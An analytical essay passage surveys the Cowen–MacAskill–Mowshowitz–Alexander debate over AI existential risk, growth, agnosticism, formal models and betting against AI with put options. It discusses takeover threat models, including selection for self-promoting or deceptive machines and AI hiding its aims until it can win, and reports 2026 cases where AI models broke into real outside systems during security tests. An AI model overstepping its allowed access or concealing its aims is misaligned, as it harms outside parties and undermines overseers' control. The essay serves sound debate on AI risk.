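MacAskill worries less than Cowen about the lost income. He told Cowen that growth has to level off eventually, because the matter within reach couldn't plausibly support growth of 2% a year for 10,000 years. Output would grow by a factor of about 10^86, and there are only some 10^67 atoms within 10,000 light years. Faster growth would therefore get humanity to the plateau sooner, but after extinction it would never get there.

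MacAskill feared that stagnation could leave the world stuck in what the astronomer Carl Sagan called the "time of perils". People might know how to make engineered pathogens, for example, but not how to defend against them. He illustrated the danger with a constant extinction risk of 0.1% a year, which adds up to about 10% over a century, 39% over five centuries and 63% over a thousand years. He also thought that a long stagnation might change people's values, though he didn't know whether for better or worse.

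AI that can do research is the most likely way out of stagnation, so MacAskill counted the danger of stagnation as one reason for faster AI, among many on both sides. By his illustrative figure, a ten-year delay that kept the world in danger for ten extra years would add about one percentage point of risk. On Ord's estimate of the risk from AI, the delay would have to cut that risk by more than a tenth to be worthwhile. It could well do so, but even someone who cares only about survival has to count the risk that delay adds.

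Cowen repeated to MacAskill that growth also makes societies safer, and MacAskill agreed up to a point. He said that growth, innovation, democracy and trust have served people well for 200 years, so promoting them is sensible when the future is hard to predict. The blogger Scott Alexander was less sure, writing in his review of *What We Owe the Future* that progress helps only if it speeds up defences more than weapons, and that nobody can be certain it will.

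MacAskill said stagnation was a worry if advanced AI takes a long time to arrive. In a later interview with 80,000 Hours, he discussed the opposite problem, a century of progress happening in a decade.

### Cowen at St Andrews

On 15 December 2022, two weeks after the release of ChatGPT, Cowen gave an online talk for a philosophy centre at the University of St Andrews. According to the abstract in CEPPA's *The Philosophy of Effective Altruism* (2022), the talk would consider how important existential risk is compared with maximising growth. Cowen began by saying that effective altruism attracted more talented young people than any other movement he knew of, and that traditional charity badly needed its challenge. He supported the movement's work on malaria and pandemics without reservation, but was more sceptical about its emphasis on existential risk, particularly from AI.

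He said he was at least fifty times more worried about nuclear war than some effective altruists who feared AI more. He expected even a very small yearly chance of nuclear war to make one likely within a thousand years. So plans for trillions of people to live among the stars in 30,000 years reminded him of Pascal's wager, the argument that even a slim chance of an infinite reward should govern how we live.

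MacAskill applied the same arithmetic to stagnation. He hopes the world can get through the dangerous period, while Cowen expects the danger to last.

The philosopher David Thorstad later showed how much depends on that difference. In *High risk, low reward* (2023), he starts from a model in which each century of human life has the same value *v* and the same risk *r* of extinction. The expected value of the future is then

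*v* × (1 − *r*) / *r*.

The future is worth only four times the value of one century if the risk is 20% per century, but almost a thousand times if the risk is 0.1%. Lowering this century's risk from 20% to 19% is worth just five years of human life, because later centuries remain just as dangerous. Bostrom had valued a reduction of one percentage point at ten million years.

Wiblin had told Cowen in 2018 that when risk is high, there is more of it to reduce. In Thorstad's model, this exactly offsets the shorter future that high risk implies, so halving this century's risk is worth half a century of human life whether the risk starts at 20% or 2%. Thorstad also tried a version in which each century's value grows with the square of the number of centuries that have passed. At 20% risk, cutting this century's risk by a tenth was still worth less than five times the value of the present century.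 He concluded that people who believe the present is very dangerous can get astronomical values for reducing risk only by assuming that the danger will soon fall to a very low level, and he found little support for that assumption.

Cowen's case is much stronger under Thorstad's model, but nobody knows which future we face. Suppose there is a 99% chance that civilisation ends within a few centuries and a 1% chance that it becomes safe and lasts a billion years. The expected length of the future is still about ten million years, nearly all of it from the 1%. To keep his short horizon, Cowen has to set aside the chance of a long future, and he can compare that chance to Pascal's wager only if it is far smaller than 1%. He told the St Andrews audience that it was not zero, but did not say how small he thought it was.

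Some of the disagreement about nuclear war comes from different views of what would follow it. Cowen accepted that a war would probably leave survivors, but thought it would set civilisation back by millennia, with no obvious way to recover. MacAskill is more hopeful. According to Alexander's review, he points out that survivors would have seeds from modern crops, and that Hiroshima restored power to some areas within a day of the atomic bomb. Hiroshima is a poor guide, since the rest of Japan could help. A more serious doubt, and MacAskill's own main one, is that people have already used most of the easily mined coal that a second industrial revolution might need.

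### Can we compare such different futures?

Cowen also doubted that anyone can calculate the value of a galaxy full of uploaded minds. His example was Parfit's "repugnant conclusion", the claim that an enormous population with lives barely worth living would be better than a smaller one with wonderful lives. Cowen thinks that creatures whose lives consist of a little muzak and a spoonful of potatoes would be so unlike us that no common unit could measure their welfare and ours. In his view, we side with the recognisable humans because we are partial to them. Hartree, in *Tyler on effective altruism (December 2022)*, connects this view with a paper Cowen published in 1996.

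The comparison between safety and speed doesn't depend on the 10^38 simulated minds, which are meaningless as a measure of value if Cowen is right. Ten billion ordinary people living on Earth for a hundred million years would be enough to make cutting risk by one percentage point worth a million years of delay.

### The wand and the three per cent

Cowen's remaining doubts were practical. If a magic wand could stop all AI progress, he said, he could "see the case for just stopping it". But he thought no one had that power, because the United Nations was too weak and China was building AI too. For him the choice was whether America or China would come first, and he wanted America to go "full steam ahead". This argument could hold even if AI is unsafe, but only if the two countries can't agree to slow down. Cowen dismissed the possibility of such an agreement without much discussion.

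Cowen was also pessimistic about alignment. Even if researchers aligned 97% of powerful systems, he said, the other 3% could reproduce and take over. Small failure rates do add up, since if each of a hundred systems had an independent 3% chance of failing, the chance that all of them were safe would be only about 5%. But one bad system would have to overpower the 97 good ones, which could presumably help stop it. And if Cowen was right that a few failures would be fatal, that is a reason to fear building such systems at all, which is hard to square with going full steam ahead.

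Cowen even suspected that people who worried about alignment had made AI more dangerous by spreading ideas about how it could do harm. *Tyler Cowen on the existential risk of AI* (2023), a reply on the blog New Savanna, defended part of their work. The blogger didn't expect AI to wipe out humanity either, but thought interpretability, the study of how neural networks work inside, was worth doing because people should understand the machines they use. Another reader objected that Cowen had not discussed how soon powerful AI might arrive. If it was only years away, his thousand-year timescale for nuclear war was little reason to put AI second.

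Cowen softened on alignment quickly, and by the time of his March 2023 essay he supported work on it.

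## Cowen's 2023 argument for going ahead, and the replies to it

Cowen posted his essay on AI and existential risk on *Marginal Revolution* on 27 March 2023, about two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4. The Free Press reprinted it that May as *There Is No Turning Back on AI* (Cowen 2023). In a little over a thousand words, with no estimates or formal model, Cowen urges Americans to "take the plunge".

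The most thorough reply came from Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI and answered the essay almost line by line. Unusually for an opponent, he shares Cowen's enthusiasm for growth and dislike of most regulation. He thinks nearly every invention from the wheel to GPT-4 has been good, and that most technologies people have suppressed would have been good too. He makes an exception for AI smarter than people, because he doesn't think it would remain a tool.

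### Is the calm ending anyway?

Cowen argued that American dominance and the absence of radical new technology had kept most living Americans in a bubble "outside of history". He was sure that AI would end the technological calm, and thought American dominance might end too, depending on what happened in Ukraine and Taiwan. He therefore wanted people to ask what they would get in return for the upheaval, instead of whether to go ahead.

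The claim about technology comes from Cowen's work on stagnation. The economics blogger Noah Smith, in a tweet that upcarta (2023) reproduces, called the essay very good but strongly disagreed with this premise, because he thought radical technological change had been under way for over a decade. Mowshowitz objected that he had gone from rotary telephones and almost no computers to a world where most people he knew spent their days on phones and the internet. He also thought that anyone who remembered March 2020 had already lived through history.

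The productivity figures mostly support Cowen, but they measure output, and his argument is about how much disruption people have lived through. Smith and Mowshowitz are more convincing on that point. If they are right, a future without advanced AI looks less chaotic than Cowen suggests, because people have already coped with a lot of change.

The argument is also somewhat circular. Cowen says the technological calm is ending because of AI, so halting AI would preserve at least part of that calm. He mentions biomedicine as another possible source of radical change but sets it aside. Only the decline of American dominance would happen regardless. Whether stasis is an option therefore depends mainly on whether anyone can stop AI, and the history of the bubble doesn't show whether they can.

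Even if the world is becoming more dangerous, that alone does not justify adding a new danger. If the chance of a global catastrophe over some period had risen from 1% to 5% for reasons unrelated to AI, and advanced AI would add three percentage points, going ahead would raise the risk to 8%. Those three points would be just as bad as they would have been when the risk was 1%. The background danger is a reason to go ahead with AI only if AI would reduce it.

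Cowen anticipated the question of whether a sensible person would board a plane without knowing if it could land, and answered that everyone faces radical uncertainty anyway. Mowshowitz replied that he would not board, and that if everyone had to fly eventually, he would work on aeroplane safety until then. He agreed with Cowen that AI could not be halted permanently, and had no hope of preventing GPT-5, but the two disagreed about whether extra time would be useful.

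### Fire, printing and radical agnosticism

Cowen writes that nobody who saw the first printing presses could have foreseen what they would do. Printing made the scientific and industrial revolutions possible, but it also spread the writings of Lenin, Hitler and Mao, and may have contributed to the religious wars of early modern Europe. He would still choose printing "in a heartbeat". He makes the same point about fire, and imagines the objections a worried neighbour might have raised.

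Cowen argues for radical agnosticism. He sees extinction as one distant possibility among many, so he thinks nobody should be very impressed that a person can describe it.

Scott Alexander replied within days in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, on Astral Codex Ten. The fallacy is to argue that a situation will be fine because it is completely uncertain. Alexander imagined astronomers spotting a hundred-mile-long alien starship on its way to Earth. Nobody would know what it would do, and few people would find that reassuring.

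Alexander suggested that Cowen might have meant that inventions have such a good safety record that only strong evidence should make us fear a new one. There have been about a hundred major inventions since the start of agriculture, and none has killed everyone. But Alexander could also point to about a dozen occasions when a more intelligent human species appeared and its predecessor died out, and it is unclear which record applies to AI.

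Laplace's rule of succession shows how much the estimate depends on whether AI is compared with the inventions or the species. If something has happened *k* times in *n* trials, the rule puts the chance of it happening next time at (*k* + 1)/(*n* + 2). That gives 1/102, or about 1%, for the hundred inventions and 13/14, or about 93%, for the dozen species. An agnostic who gave the inventions nine times the weight of the species would estimate roughly 10%.

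The species are a poor comparison because nobody designed them and the changes took hundreds of thousands of years. Alexander used them only to show how easily someone can pick a convenient record. But even the inventions, the comparison that suits Cowen best, leave a risk of about 1%. That is ten times the reduction in risk that Gowers thought worth eight million lives.

Alexander also considered the idea that extinction is one outcome among a hundred, so its probability is about 1%. This reasoning fails because the outcomes are not equally likely, and because anyone could lower the estimate by thinking up more harmless ones. People also can't treat the risk as zero until someone proves otherwise. Early in 2020, some doctors said there was no evidence that the new coronavirus spread between people, when they should have said that nobody had checked.

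Alexander put the chance of AI causing human extinction at 33% and challenged Cowen to give his own number. He added that a person with no information about a statement should assign it a 50% probability. That rule fails for the same reason that counting scenarios does. Ignorance alone doesn't support any particular number, since someone equally ignorant about extinction, permanent tyranny and a tolerable future could instead give each a third.

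Cowen's agnosticism can be better defended with an argument he did not spell out in the essay. If nobody can put a believable probability on the outcomes, people can't choose by expected value, so they should fall back on policies that have worked in many different circumstances. Growth and open innovation have worked for a long time. MacAskill had accepted something similar in 2022, and Mowshowitz read the essay as an application of *Stubborn Attachments* to AI. But this record comes from technologies that people operated, and it is disputed whether it carries over to systems that act for themselves.

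Cowen's agnosticism is also inconsistent, because he is less unsure of AI's benefits than of its dangers. He expects the good from AI to "considerably outweigh the bad", and says it could help with other existential risks and extend American dominance. Those are medium- and long-term predictions, which he says nobody is good at making.

Mowshowitz thought Cowen had exaggerated how unpredictable technology is. He argued that someone who watched early humans master fire could have guessed that they would harness more of nature, spread across the Earth and push other animals aside. He considers his own forecast just as broad, so he doesn't need to know how it would come about. If people build minds that are smarter and faster than their own, can be copied, and have goals, those minds will probably end up in control.

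He is right that a forecast can be broad and still useful, but his next argument is weaker. He argued that most possible minds would want a world with nothing that people value, so true agnosticism should make us pessimistic. That would follow if developers picked minds at random, but they train models on human writing and reject the ones that behave badly, which makes some kinds of mind far more likely than others. How well this works is an empirical question.

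One commenter distinguished predicting a technology's long-term effects on society from predicting its technical failures, which neither man had done clearly. Engineers in 1950 could say that a particular reactor design might melt down, even though nobody could have said what nuclear power would do to society over a century. Cowen allows that people can predict the short-term effects of a technology, "albeit imperfectly". If losing control of an AI system is a technical failure like a meltdown, people can study it now, and the history of printing is largely irrelevant. This is the most useful reply to the essay because it identifies a specific danger without disputing Cowen's scepticism about long-range social forecasts.

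### Do long arguments breed pessimism?

Cowen found it distressing to read about people arguing themselves into fear of AI. He thought that destruction is easy to describe, while explaining how a good future would work takes a lot of detail, so people who keep imagining the future from scratch become gloomier the longer they go on. He was especially suspicious of nine-part arguments built on eight new concepts from LessWrong, a forum where many of the arguments about AI risk first appeared.

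Long arguments do deserve suspicion. If a conclusion depends on nine steps all being true, and each is 90% likely given the ones before, it is only 39% likely. At 80% a step, it is 13% likely. Readers who agree with every step can easily miss this. But when several routes lead to the same result, each additional route makes that result more likely. If nine independent dangers each have a 5% chance of happening, there is a 37% chance that at least one will.

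Mowshowitz says his argument is of the second kind, because he expects people to lose control in one way or another. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith wrote the best-known argument of the first kind, *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022). He split the question into six steps, including whether people will be able to build advanced agents by 2070, whether aligned ones will be much harder to build than misaligned ones, and whether the misaligned ones could disempower humanity. His probabilities multiply to about 5%:

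0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.05.

He later raised his estimate to more than 10%. So a careful person can follow a long chain of argument and reach a probability that is fairly low but still too high to ignore.

Mowshowitz denied that people worried about AI reason the way Cowen described. In his view, they worry because it is easier for somebody to build a dangerous system than for everybody to make sure nobody does.

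There is some direct evidence on whether discussion makes people gloomier. In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute had eleven people who were worried about AI and eleven sceptics read and debate for about two months. According to its report, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), the worried group's median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.1% to 0.12%. The debate did not make the worried participants more pessimistic, but the study was small, the participants had settled opinions, and the bias Cowen describes could have affected the worried ones years earlier.

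### AI against other dangers

Cowen says in a single sentence, without examples, that AI could help with other existential risks. The claim is important because his argument about the end of stasis gives no reason to think that AI reduces the background danger, and this could be one.

Ord's estimates can be used as a rough test. Subtracting AI's one in ten from his total leaves about one in fifteen, or 7%, for everything else. If AI halved all the other risks, it would remove about three and a half percentage points of risk and add ten. Even if it eliminated them, it would remove only about seven points.

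Cowen would reject those inputs, since he worries much more about nuclear war than Ord does. His case is also stronger if the other dangers would otherwise last for many centuries, and their duration matters a great deal in formal models of stagnation. But then he needs some reason to think AI would make nuclear war less likely. AI may also help people who want to cause harm, for example by engineering a pathogen.

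Some of the protective benefits may not require the systems that Mowshowitz fears. He was happy to accept GPT-4, including its plug-ins. AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind program that predicts the shapes of proteins, helps researchers design vaccines and pursues no goals in the wider world. A society could in principle use tools like these against other dangers while holding back more capable agents. In practice the two are hard to separate, because a general model that is good at biology is usually good at many other things.

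### The lead over China

In the essay, Cowen placed his main hope for safety in American power. He thought AI might extend American dominance "just a bit more", which he considered critically important. If Americans waited, he argued, they would face a "more Chinese" version of the alignment problem. He still saw no chance of international cooperation, since governments could not even revive the World Trade Organization or stop the war in Ukraine.

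Mowshowitz answered that this attitude would itself make the race faster and less safe. He doubted that China could make real progress without imitating American work, a view that has become harder to defend since DeepSeek and other Chinese companies released strong models. His stronger argument was that cooperation and alignment both looked difficult, so Cowen had no reason to dismiss cooperation and still pursue alignment.

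He also argued that whether to go ahead is a separate question from how large the risk is. In his example, whose numbers he did not endorse, AI built in America has a 50% chance of killing everyone, and AI built in China has a 75% chance. Perhaps Americans should then go ahead "with heavy hearts", but the risk would still be 50%, and having no better option would be no reason to call it distant.

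The safety gained from a delay matters as much as who wins. Suppose a rushed American project has a 20% chance of ending in catastrophe, a careful one has a 10% chance, and a Chinese one has a 25% chance. If China has a 20% chance of winning even when America rushes, the overall risk of catastrophe is 21%. Taking more care lowers that risk unless it raises China's chance of winning above 73%. But if extra care only cuts the American project's risk from 20% to 18%, the delay increases the overall risk once China's chance of winning passes 43%.

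These figures are invented and cover only the risk of catastrophe. Someone who also fears Chinese dominance would accept more danger to avoid it. Cowen's argument is strongest for someone who thinks researchers would learn very little during a delay. That would be a strange belief for a supporter of alignment research, unless they also think the research can advance only as fast as AI itself.

### A civilisation that turns intelligence away

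Near the end of the essay, Cowen asks what kind of civilisation refuses the challenge of "more… intelligence". He suspects a society with so little self-confidence might perish with or without AI. He says Americans built, or at least tolerated, a decentralised society so that they could take plunges like this one.

Mowshowitz answered that a civilisation refuses when it wants to survive. He would gladly make living people or their children more intelligent, but he saw no reason to welcome alien minds whose values nobody could predict. Alexander found the claim about American society funny, because he thinks Americans have become very good at strangling innovation. He joked that they had finally met a problem that only obstructionists and overactive regulators could solve.

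Cowen may be right that a habit of refusing new things weakens a society. He and Mowshowitz agree that rules against new housing, clean energy and medical trials have done a lot of harm. But it doesn't follow that every refusal is a sign of decline. Cowen was wary of genetic engineering in 2018, and he did not accuse others who worried about it of lacking confidence. His rhetorical question is the weakest part of the essay, because anyone could ask it about any technology, including the few he would rather do without.

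### Alignment work without a pause

Cowen did pay for some alignment work, and he wrote in an April post on Marginal Revolution (2023) that he was "all for" funding AI safety. He also praised effective altruists and the LessWrong community for their remarkable influence, which he said everyone should respect, whether or not they agreed with them.

Cowen's praise was partly a criticism. He quoted two LessWrong writers who thought their community's ideas had played a substantial part in the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and who wished none of the three existed. He concluded that people who warned of doom were in practice "the greatest accelerationists". He also predicted that talk of extinction would put national security officials in charge of AI, because voters and politicians trust them with that kind of threat, and he doubted that the worriers would like the result. He thinks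 safety work depends on progress, because few people fund research into the dangers of a technology that isn't advancing.

Cowen's support for alignment research is hard to reconcile with his agnosticism. Alignment researchers need some idea of how a system might fail in order to have something to work on. By paying for their research, Cowen in effect accepts that people can foresee some dangers well enough to reduce them. The essay would be more consistent if he limited his agnosticism to AI's long-run effects on society, but then he could not use it to dismiss warnings about near-term loss of control.

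In *Response to Tyler Cowen on AI risk*, Leopold Aschenbrenner, who later worked on alignment at OpenAI, compared the debate to the early pandemic, when one camp wanted lockdown forever and another wanted to let the virus spread. He thought the best course had been to produce vaccines as fast as possible while people took voluntary precautions. For AI, he proposed a similar crash programme on alignment, modelled on Operation Warp Speed, the American effort to develop Covid vaccines. Cowen could accept most of that. They would disagree only if the programme produced no solution in time, because someone would then have to decide whether to wait.

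### The demand for a model

In the weeks after the essay, Cowen also complained that the people who feared AI had never turned their fears into a proper scientific model. He first criticised Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation in San Francisco. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), Hendrycks argued that companies and armies would compete by handing more and more work to AI, and that the systems that spread fastest would tend to be selfish and deceptive. He put the probability of doom above 80%.

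Cowen replied to Hendrycks in Marginal Revolution's *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?* (2023). He wrote that biologists and economists have plenty of formal models of selection, and asked why Hendrycks had not used one. He wanted any such model to reflect that people choose which AI systems to copy. People prefer the systems that please them, he argued, just as they preferred GPT-4 to its predecessor, and few want ruthless assistants. He also wanted the model to allow for contracts between people and machines. He ended by asking whether he could talk Hendrycks down to 79%.

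The point about contracts comes from the economic theory of principals and agents, which deals with how one party, the principal, can get another, the agent, to work in the principal's interest. If the agent doesn't mind risk, the principal can solve this problem by charging a fixed fee and letting the agent keep everything it earns beyond that. The agent then bears the full cost of any laziness or waste, so it works as efficiently as if it owned the business.

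Such contracts work only if the agent wants something the principal can offer and can't take it without the principal's consent. An employee in a country with courts meets both conditions. An AI system powerful enough to worry Hendrycks might be able to take what it wants, so contracts help most while AI is still weak. Cowen partly concedes this when he says people can use such contracts "at least for some while".

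*The Selfish Machine?*, by Boudry and Friederich, supports his point about selection, arguing that selection by people need not favour selfish machines. Dogs are a comparable case, since people bred them from wolves for company. But people select for what pleases them, which isn't always what is good for them. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update, trained partly on users' approval, because it flattered them too much.

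Cowen widened the challenge a few days later in Marginal Revolution's *This GPT-4 answer speaks for itself* (2023). He had asked GPT-4 for the leading refereed paper in a science journal that used a formal model to show that the risk was fairly high. The answer listed a report on malicious uses of AI and Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, neither of which met the description. Cowen had also asked well-informed people without finding one, and he thought Carlsmith's report didn't come close. If the danger really were 30% or more, he thought, someone should be able to model its basic mechanics. He allowed that the lack of a model didn't prove the worriers wrong, but he asked young people to consider what they would infer from it in any other field.

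Richard Ngo, who worked on governance at OpenAI, replied in the comments, and Cowen republished his reply as a Marginal Revolution post, *From the comments, on AI safety* (2023). Ngo agreed that alignment researchers had not tried hard enough to clarify their arguments in formal papers. He knew of only one peer-reviewed paper that made the case for AI risk, a 2022 article in *AI Magazine*. (His own paper, then under review, appeared at a leading machine-learning conference in 2024.) But he didn't think a formal model would explain much. He wanted to show that power-seeking AI was a credible hypothesis, and he thought that if it was, people should investigate it whether they put the chance at 10% or 90%.

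Cowen repeated the challenge on the EconTalk podcast in May. The forum post *Tyler Cowen’s challenge to develop an ‘actual mathematical model’ for AI X-Risk* quotes his comparison with Covid and climate change, where he said people can look at the models, decide whether they like the assumptions and test the results against data. He said that after about twenty years of serious discussion about AI and extinction, "there isn't a single model done".

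One reader of that post responded with Carlsmith's six steps. Another had built a small simulation in which alignment improves at first, then collapses once AI becomes better at deceiving people than they are at supervising it. They sent it to Cowen, who agreed it was cool but not actual evidence. A third thought modelling something so uncertain would be a "pretense of knowledge", a phrase from Friedrich Hayek, one of Cowen's favourite economists. Someone else asked what model, ten million years ago, could have warned the ground sloths about the descendants of chimpanzees.

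The Hayekian objection is awkward for Cowen because in March he held that nobody could foresee the results of a radical technology, and by May he was asking for a model of them that people could test against data. He can fairly reply that anyone who claims to know the risk is 80% should show how they worked it out, while an agnostic has no estimate to justify. But if the future is as unpredictable as he says, the lack of a model is little evidence about the danger, because there would be no good model of a safe outcome either, and Cowen has not produced one.

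That August, *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* took up the task as Carlsmith had, using a model that breaks the risk into stages: whether people develop advanced AI, whether it is misaligned, whether it then does serious damage, and whether people can recover. Models like this let people find which stage they disagree about. They do not explain how a catastrophe would happen, which is what Cowen had asked for, and their probabilities are still personal judgements.

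### A model at last

In October 2023 Cowen announced that "we finally have a model of some of these claims", referring to a draft by the economists Jeffrey Ely and Balázs Szentes. *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (Ely and Szentes, 2024) describes an economy in which profit-seeking firms use AI to automate production, including the production of more AI. Some machines distort production so that it yields more machines like themselves and fewer goods for people. Unless AI systems are perfectly transparent, these machines upset any efficient arrangement of the economy. In the only stable outcome under competition, human consumption falls to catastrophic levels.

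A much simpler calculation illustrates the mechanism. Suppose self-promoting machines multiply *s* percentage points a year faster than ordinary ones, and people find and scrap *d* per cent of the self-promoting machines each year. Their share grows if *s* is larger than *d*, and they die out if it is smaller. If *s* is 5 and people scrap none, one self-promoting machine in a million becomes half of the total in about 280 years. If the 5-point advantage applies every month instead, it takes about 23 years.

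Cowen's suggestions from April fit this model. If customers buy the machines that serve them best, ordinary machines multiply faster and *s* may be negative. The danger is greatest when customers can't tell the machines apart, which is why Ely and Szentes stress transparency.

He made further objections in the Marginal Revolution post *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). Ely and Szentes assume constant returns to scale, meaning that doubling every input doubles output. If costs rise as machines multiply, it will be harder for self-promoting ones to keep spreading. As Cowen understood the draft, people's only defence was to destroy a bad machine when they caught it, and he wanted to let them use contracts too. He also suggested that such machines might spread at the expense of other machines rather than of people.

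All of these are reasonable, but each would need its own model to show whether it prevents the catastrophe or only slows it. Rising costs, for example, would limit the number of self-promoting machines, but not necessarily before the machines had taken most of the resources people depend on.

The exchange supported Cowen's view of method more than his view of risk. Once a model existed, he could name the assumptions he would change, which was much more useful than trading intuitions about the printing press. Ngo was also partly right, because Ely and Szentes proved a result about a hypothetical economy and did not estimate how likely a real catastrophe is. They also showed that a standard economic model can produce the disaster that Cowen had called a distant possibility.

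### What the evidence since 2023 does to agnosticism

When Cowen wrote the essay, the argument over losing control of AI was almost entirely theoretical. Researchers have since observed capable systems misbehaving. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic discussed four cases it had disclosed that summer, in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation but had mistakenly connected them to the internet. One model uploaded malicious software to a public repository.

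Anthropic judged that the models had behaved in a misaligned way. The models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. Meta and Google confirmed that their models had also entered real companies' systems during tests, as CNN reported in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (August 2026) and The Indian Express reported in *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (September 2026).

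The incidents support the comparison with nuclear reactors. Alignment researchers had warned for years that a capable system might pursue its assigned task in ways nobody intended, and this is roughly what happened. Evidently, people can foresee some failures of a radical technology, at least in outline. But the cases fall well short of what Mowshowitz feared. Human error made them possible, Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in its four cases, and the models were trying to complete tests rather than gain power for themselves.

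In October 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reviewed Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as of July. METR's best guess, in *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, was that Anthropic was right. It based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and less on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. It called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

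Three and a half years after Cowen's essay, with far more capable models in use, outside experts still think the present danger of catastrophe is low, which gives his argument some support. Anyone who expected GPT-4's immediate successors to end the world was wrong. But companies are working hard to make models more capable, as Cowen wants them to, and a risk that is low because capabilities are limited will not stay low as models improve unless safety methods improve too.

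METR's judgement is also more specific than radical agnosticism. It applies to particular models at a particular time, and people can check the reason for it again when the next models arrive. The doubts about whether anyone would notice a rising risk are real, but they strengthen Alexander's point that uncertainty isn't safety.

Someone with even a rough probability can learn from evidence like this. Suppose you think there is a 10% chance that advanced AI will prove very hard to control. You also think that incidents like Anthropic's would be 80% likely by now if that were true, and 40% likely if it were not. After the incidents, your estimate should rise to

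(0.10 × 0.80) / (0.10 × 0.80 + 0.90 × 0.40) ≈ 18%.

Other people would choose other numbers, and someone who thought such incidents equally likely either way would not change their estimate at all. But someone who refuses to give a starting probability cannot say how much an incident should change it. Cowen's agnosticism protected him from false precision in 2023, but its main practical drawback is that he cannot say what kind of laboratory result should make him more worried. He has looked to market prices for evidence of danger instead.

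## Whether people who fear AI should bet on it, 2023 to 2026

Cowen argues that if AI were likely to cause a disaster, investors would notice the growing evidence and market prices would show it. He also asks people who fear AI whether they hold any investment that would pay off as the disaster came closer. Few do, and he suspects that deep down they don't believe their own forecasts.

Cowen's appeal to market prices, like his demand for a model, doesn't fit well with his agnosticism about AI. It works better as a challenge to people who say they know what AI will do.

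### Insurance against a crash

The British science writer Tom Chivers gave two reasons for not betting against shares: his middle forecast was that AI would boost the economy enormously, so the bet would lose money, and if AI killed everyone, which he saw as a real chance, his winnings would be useless. Cowen quoted him in *Mistakes in financial economics* (Marginal Revolution, August 2026) and replied that Chivers could keep his shares and spend $5,000 or $10,000 a year on puts that were far "out of the money".

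A *put* gives its owner the right to sell something at a fixed price until a fixed date. Suppose a share index stands at 100, and a one-year put with a selling price of 60 costs 0.60. The put is worthless at the end of the year unless the index has fallen below 60. If the index crashes to 30, the owner can buy at 30 and sell at 60, gaining fifty times the price of the put. If it falls only to 50, the gain is about 17 times the price.

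A put that costs 1 and pays 50 in a crash breaks even if the chance of a crash is 2%, since 50 × 0.02 = 1. It helps the buyer only if the crash comes before the catastrophe and money is useful in between. Even at these fair odds, with a 2% chance of a crash each year, someone who bought these puts for ten years would have an 82% chance of collecting nothing. Cowen accepts that the buyer usually loses, and says a worrier who turns out to be wrong can think of the puts as a mistaken insurance policy.

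Cowen's reply to Chivers is correct as a point about finance. Puts are useless in the two cases Chivers described, a boom and an extinction, but they pay off in a third, where AI causes a crash and people survive it for a while. Cowen thinks many of the bad scenarios, perhaps almost all, include such a stage.

But that doesn't mean everyone who fears AI should buy puts. The table shows the average payoff per dollar spent on 50-to-1 puts, counting only crashes that come before an AI catastrophe and spreading each person's risk evenly over the years.

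| Chance of an AI catastrophe | Chance per year | Payoff per dollar if a crash always comes first | Payoff per dollar if a crash comes first half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% within 100 years | 0.1% | $0.05 | $0.03 |
| 10% within 30 years | 0.35% | $0.18 | $0.09 |
| 33% within 30 years | 1.3% | $0.66 | $0.33 |
| 50% within 10 years | 6.7% | $3.35 | $1.67 |

The top row is roughly Toby Ord's estimate, and at those odds the puts are a terrible investment. Puts also pay out in ordinary crashes and in false alarms about AI. If those payouts returned 50 cents for each dollar spent on puts, the puts would become worthwhile in the third row, provided a crash always came before extinction, but they would still lose money in the first two. A 10% chance of extinction within 30 years easily justifies a large safety effort, but someone who believed in that chance could still sensibly refuse Cowen's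 bet.

The challenge is fair to people in the bottom row, who see a high probability of catastrophe soon. Cowen's follow-up post on Marginal Revolution, *Adding to the barrel of finance fallacies* (2026), rightly addresses safety advocates with "relatively extreme views".

Buying puts is also only one way to act on a belief. Jacob Tsimerman's move from mathematics to AI safety was surely a bigger sacrifice than spending $10,000 a year on puts. Cowen can reply that a career in AI safety brings status and friends, while a put brings only money. But unlike a put, the career also offers a chance to reduce the danger.

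### Would there be a warning?

One reader on Twitter rejected the idea that a crash would leave time to collect on a bet. He thought AI systems would control all infrastructure before any humans started worrying about a takeover. Cowen replied that the reader himself was already worried. He found it absurd for people to think they can see the problem coming but nobody else will, even as incidents multiply. He also asked why they hold the view so strongly if the coming evidence won't persuade anyone else.

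This is a good answer to anyone who expects years of worsening accidents. It is weaker against someone who fears a sudden takeover for theoretical reasons, such as the idea that a capable system would hide its aims until it could win. That person expects little public evidence before the takeover, so investors would have little to notice. Cowen concedes that the position isn't strictly self-contradictory. Share prices could also keep rising while people lost control, if companies run mostly by AI kept making large profits.

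Rob Wiblin raised some practical objections, and Cowen answered most of them. Wiblin said that worriers don't know which shares would fall. Cowen replied that if the damage is confined to a few companies, the risk isn't very systemic. A worrier who expects general damage can buy puts on a whole index.

Wiblin also said that worriers don't know when the trouble will come. Cowen replied that they should buy some puts anyway, and that they don't need ten-year contracts because they can buy new ones as the old ones expire. The arithmetic partly supports him. If someone spends $10,000 a year on puts that pay 50 to 1 in a crash, one crash brings in $500,000. If the money would otherwise have earned 5% a year, the buyer can wait about 25 years for that crash before falling behind.

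Cowen added that if the world ends too suddenly for anyone to cash in, people who bought puts with their savings will have lost nothing, because they would never have spent the money. That is true of savings they would have kept until the end, but a person who expects the end within ten years could instead save less and enjoy the money now.

### The worriers who bet on a boom

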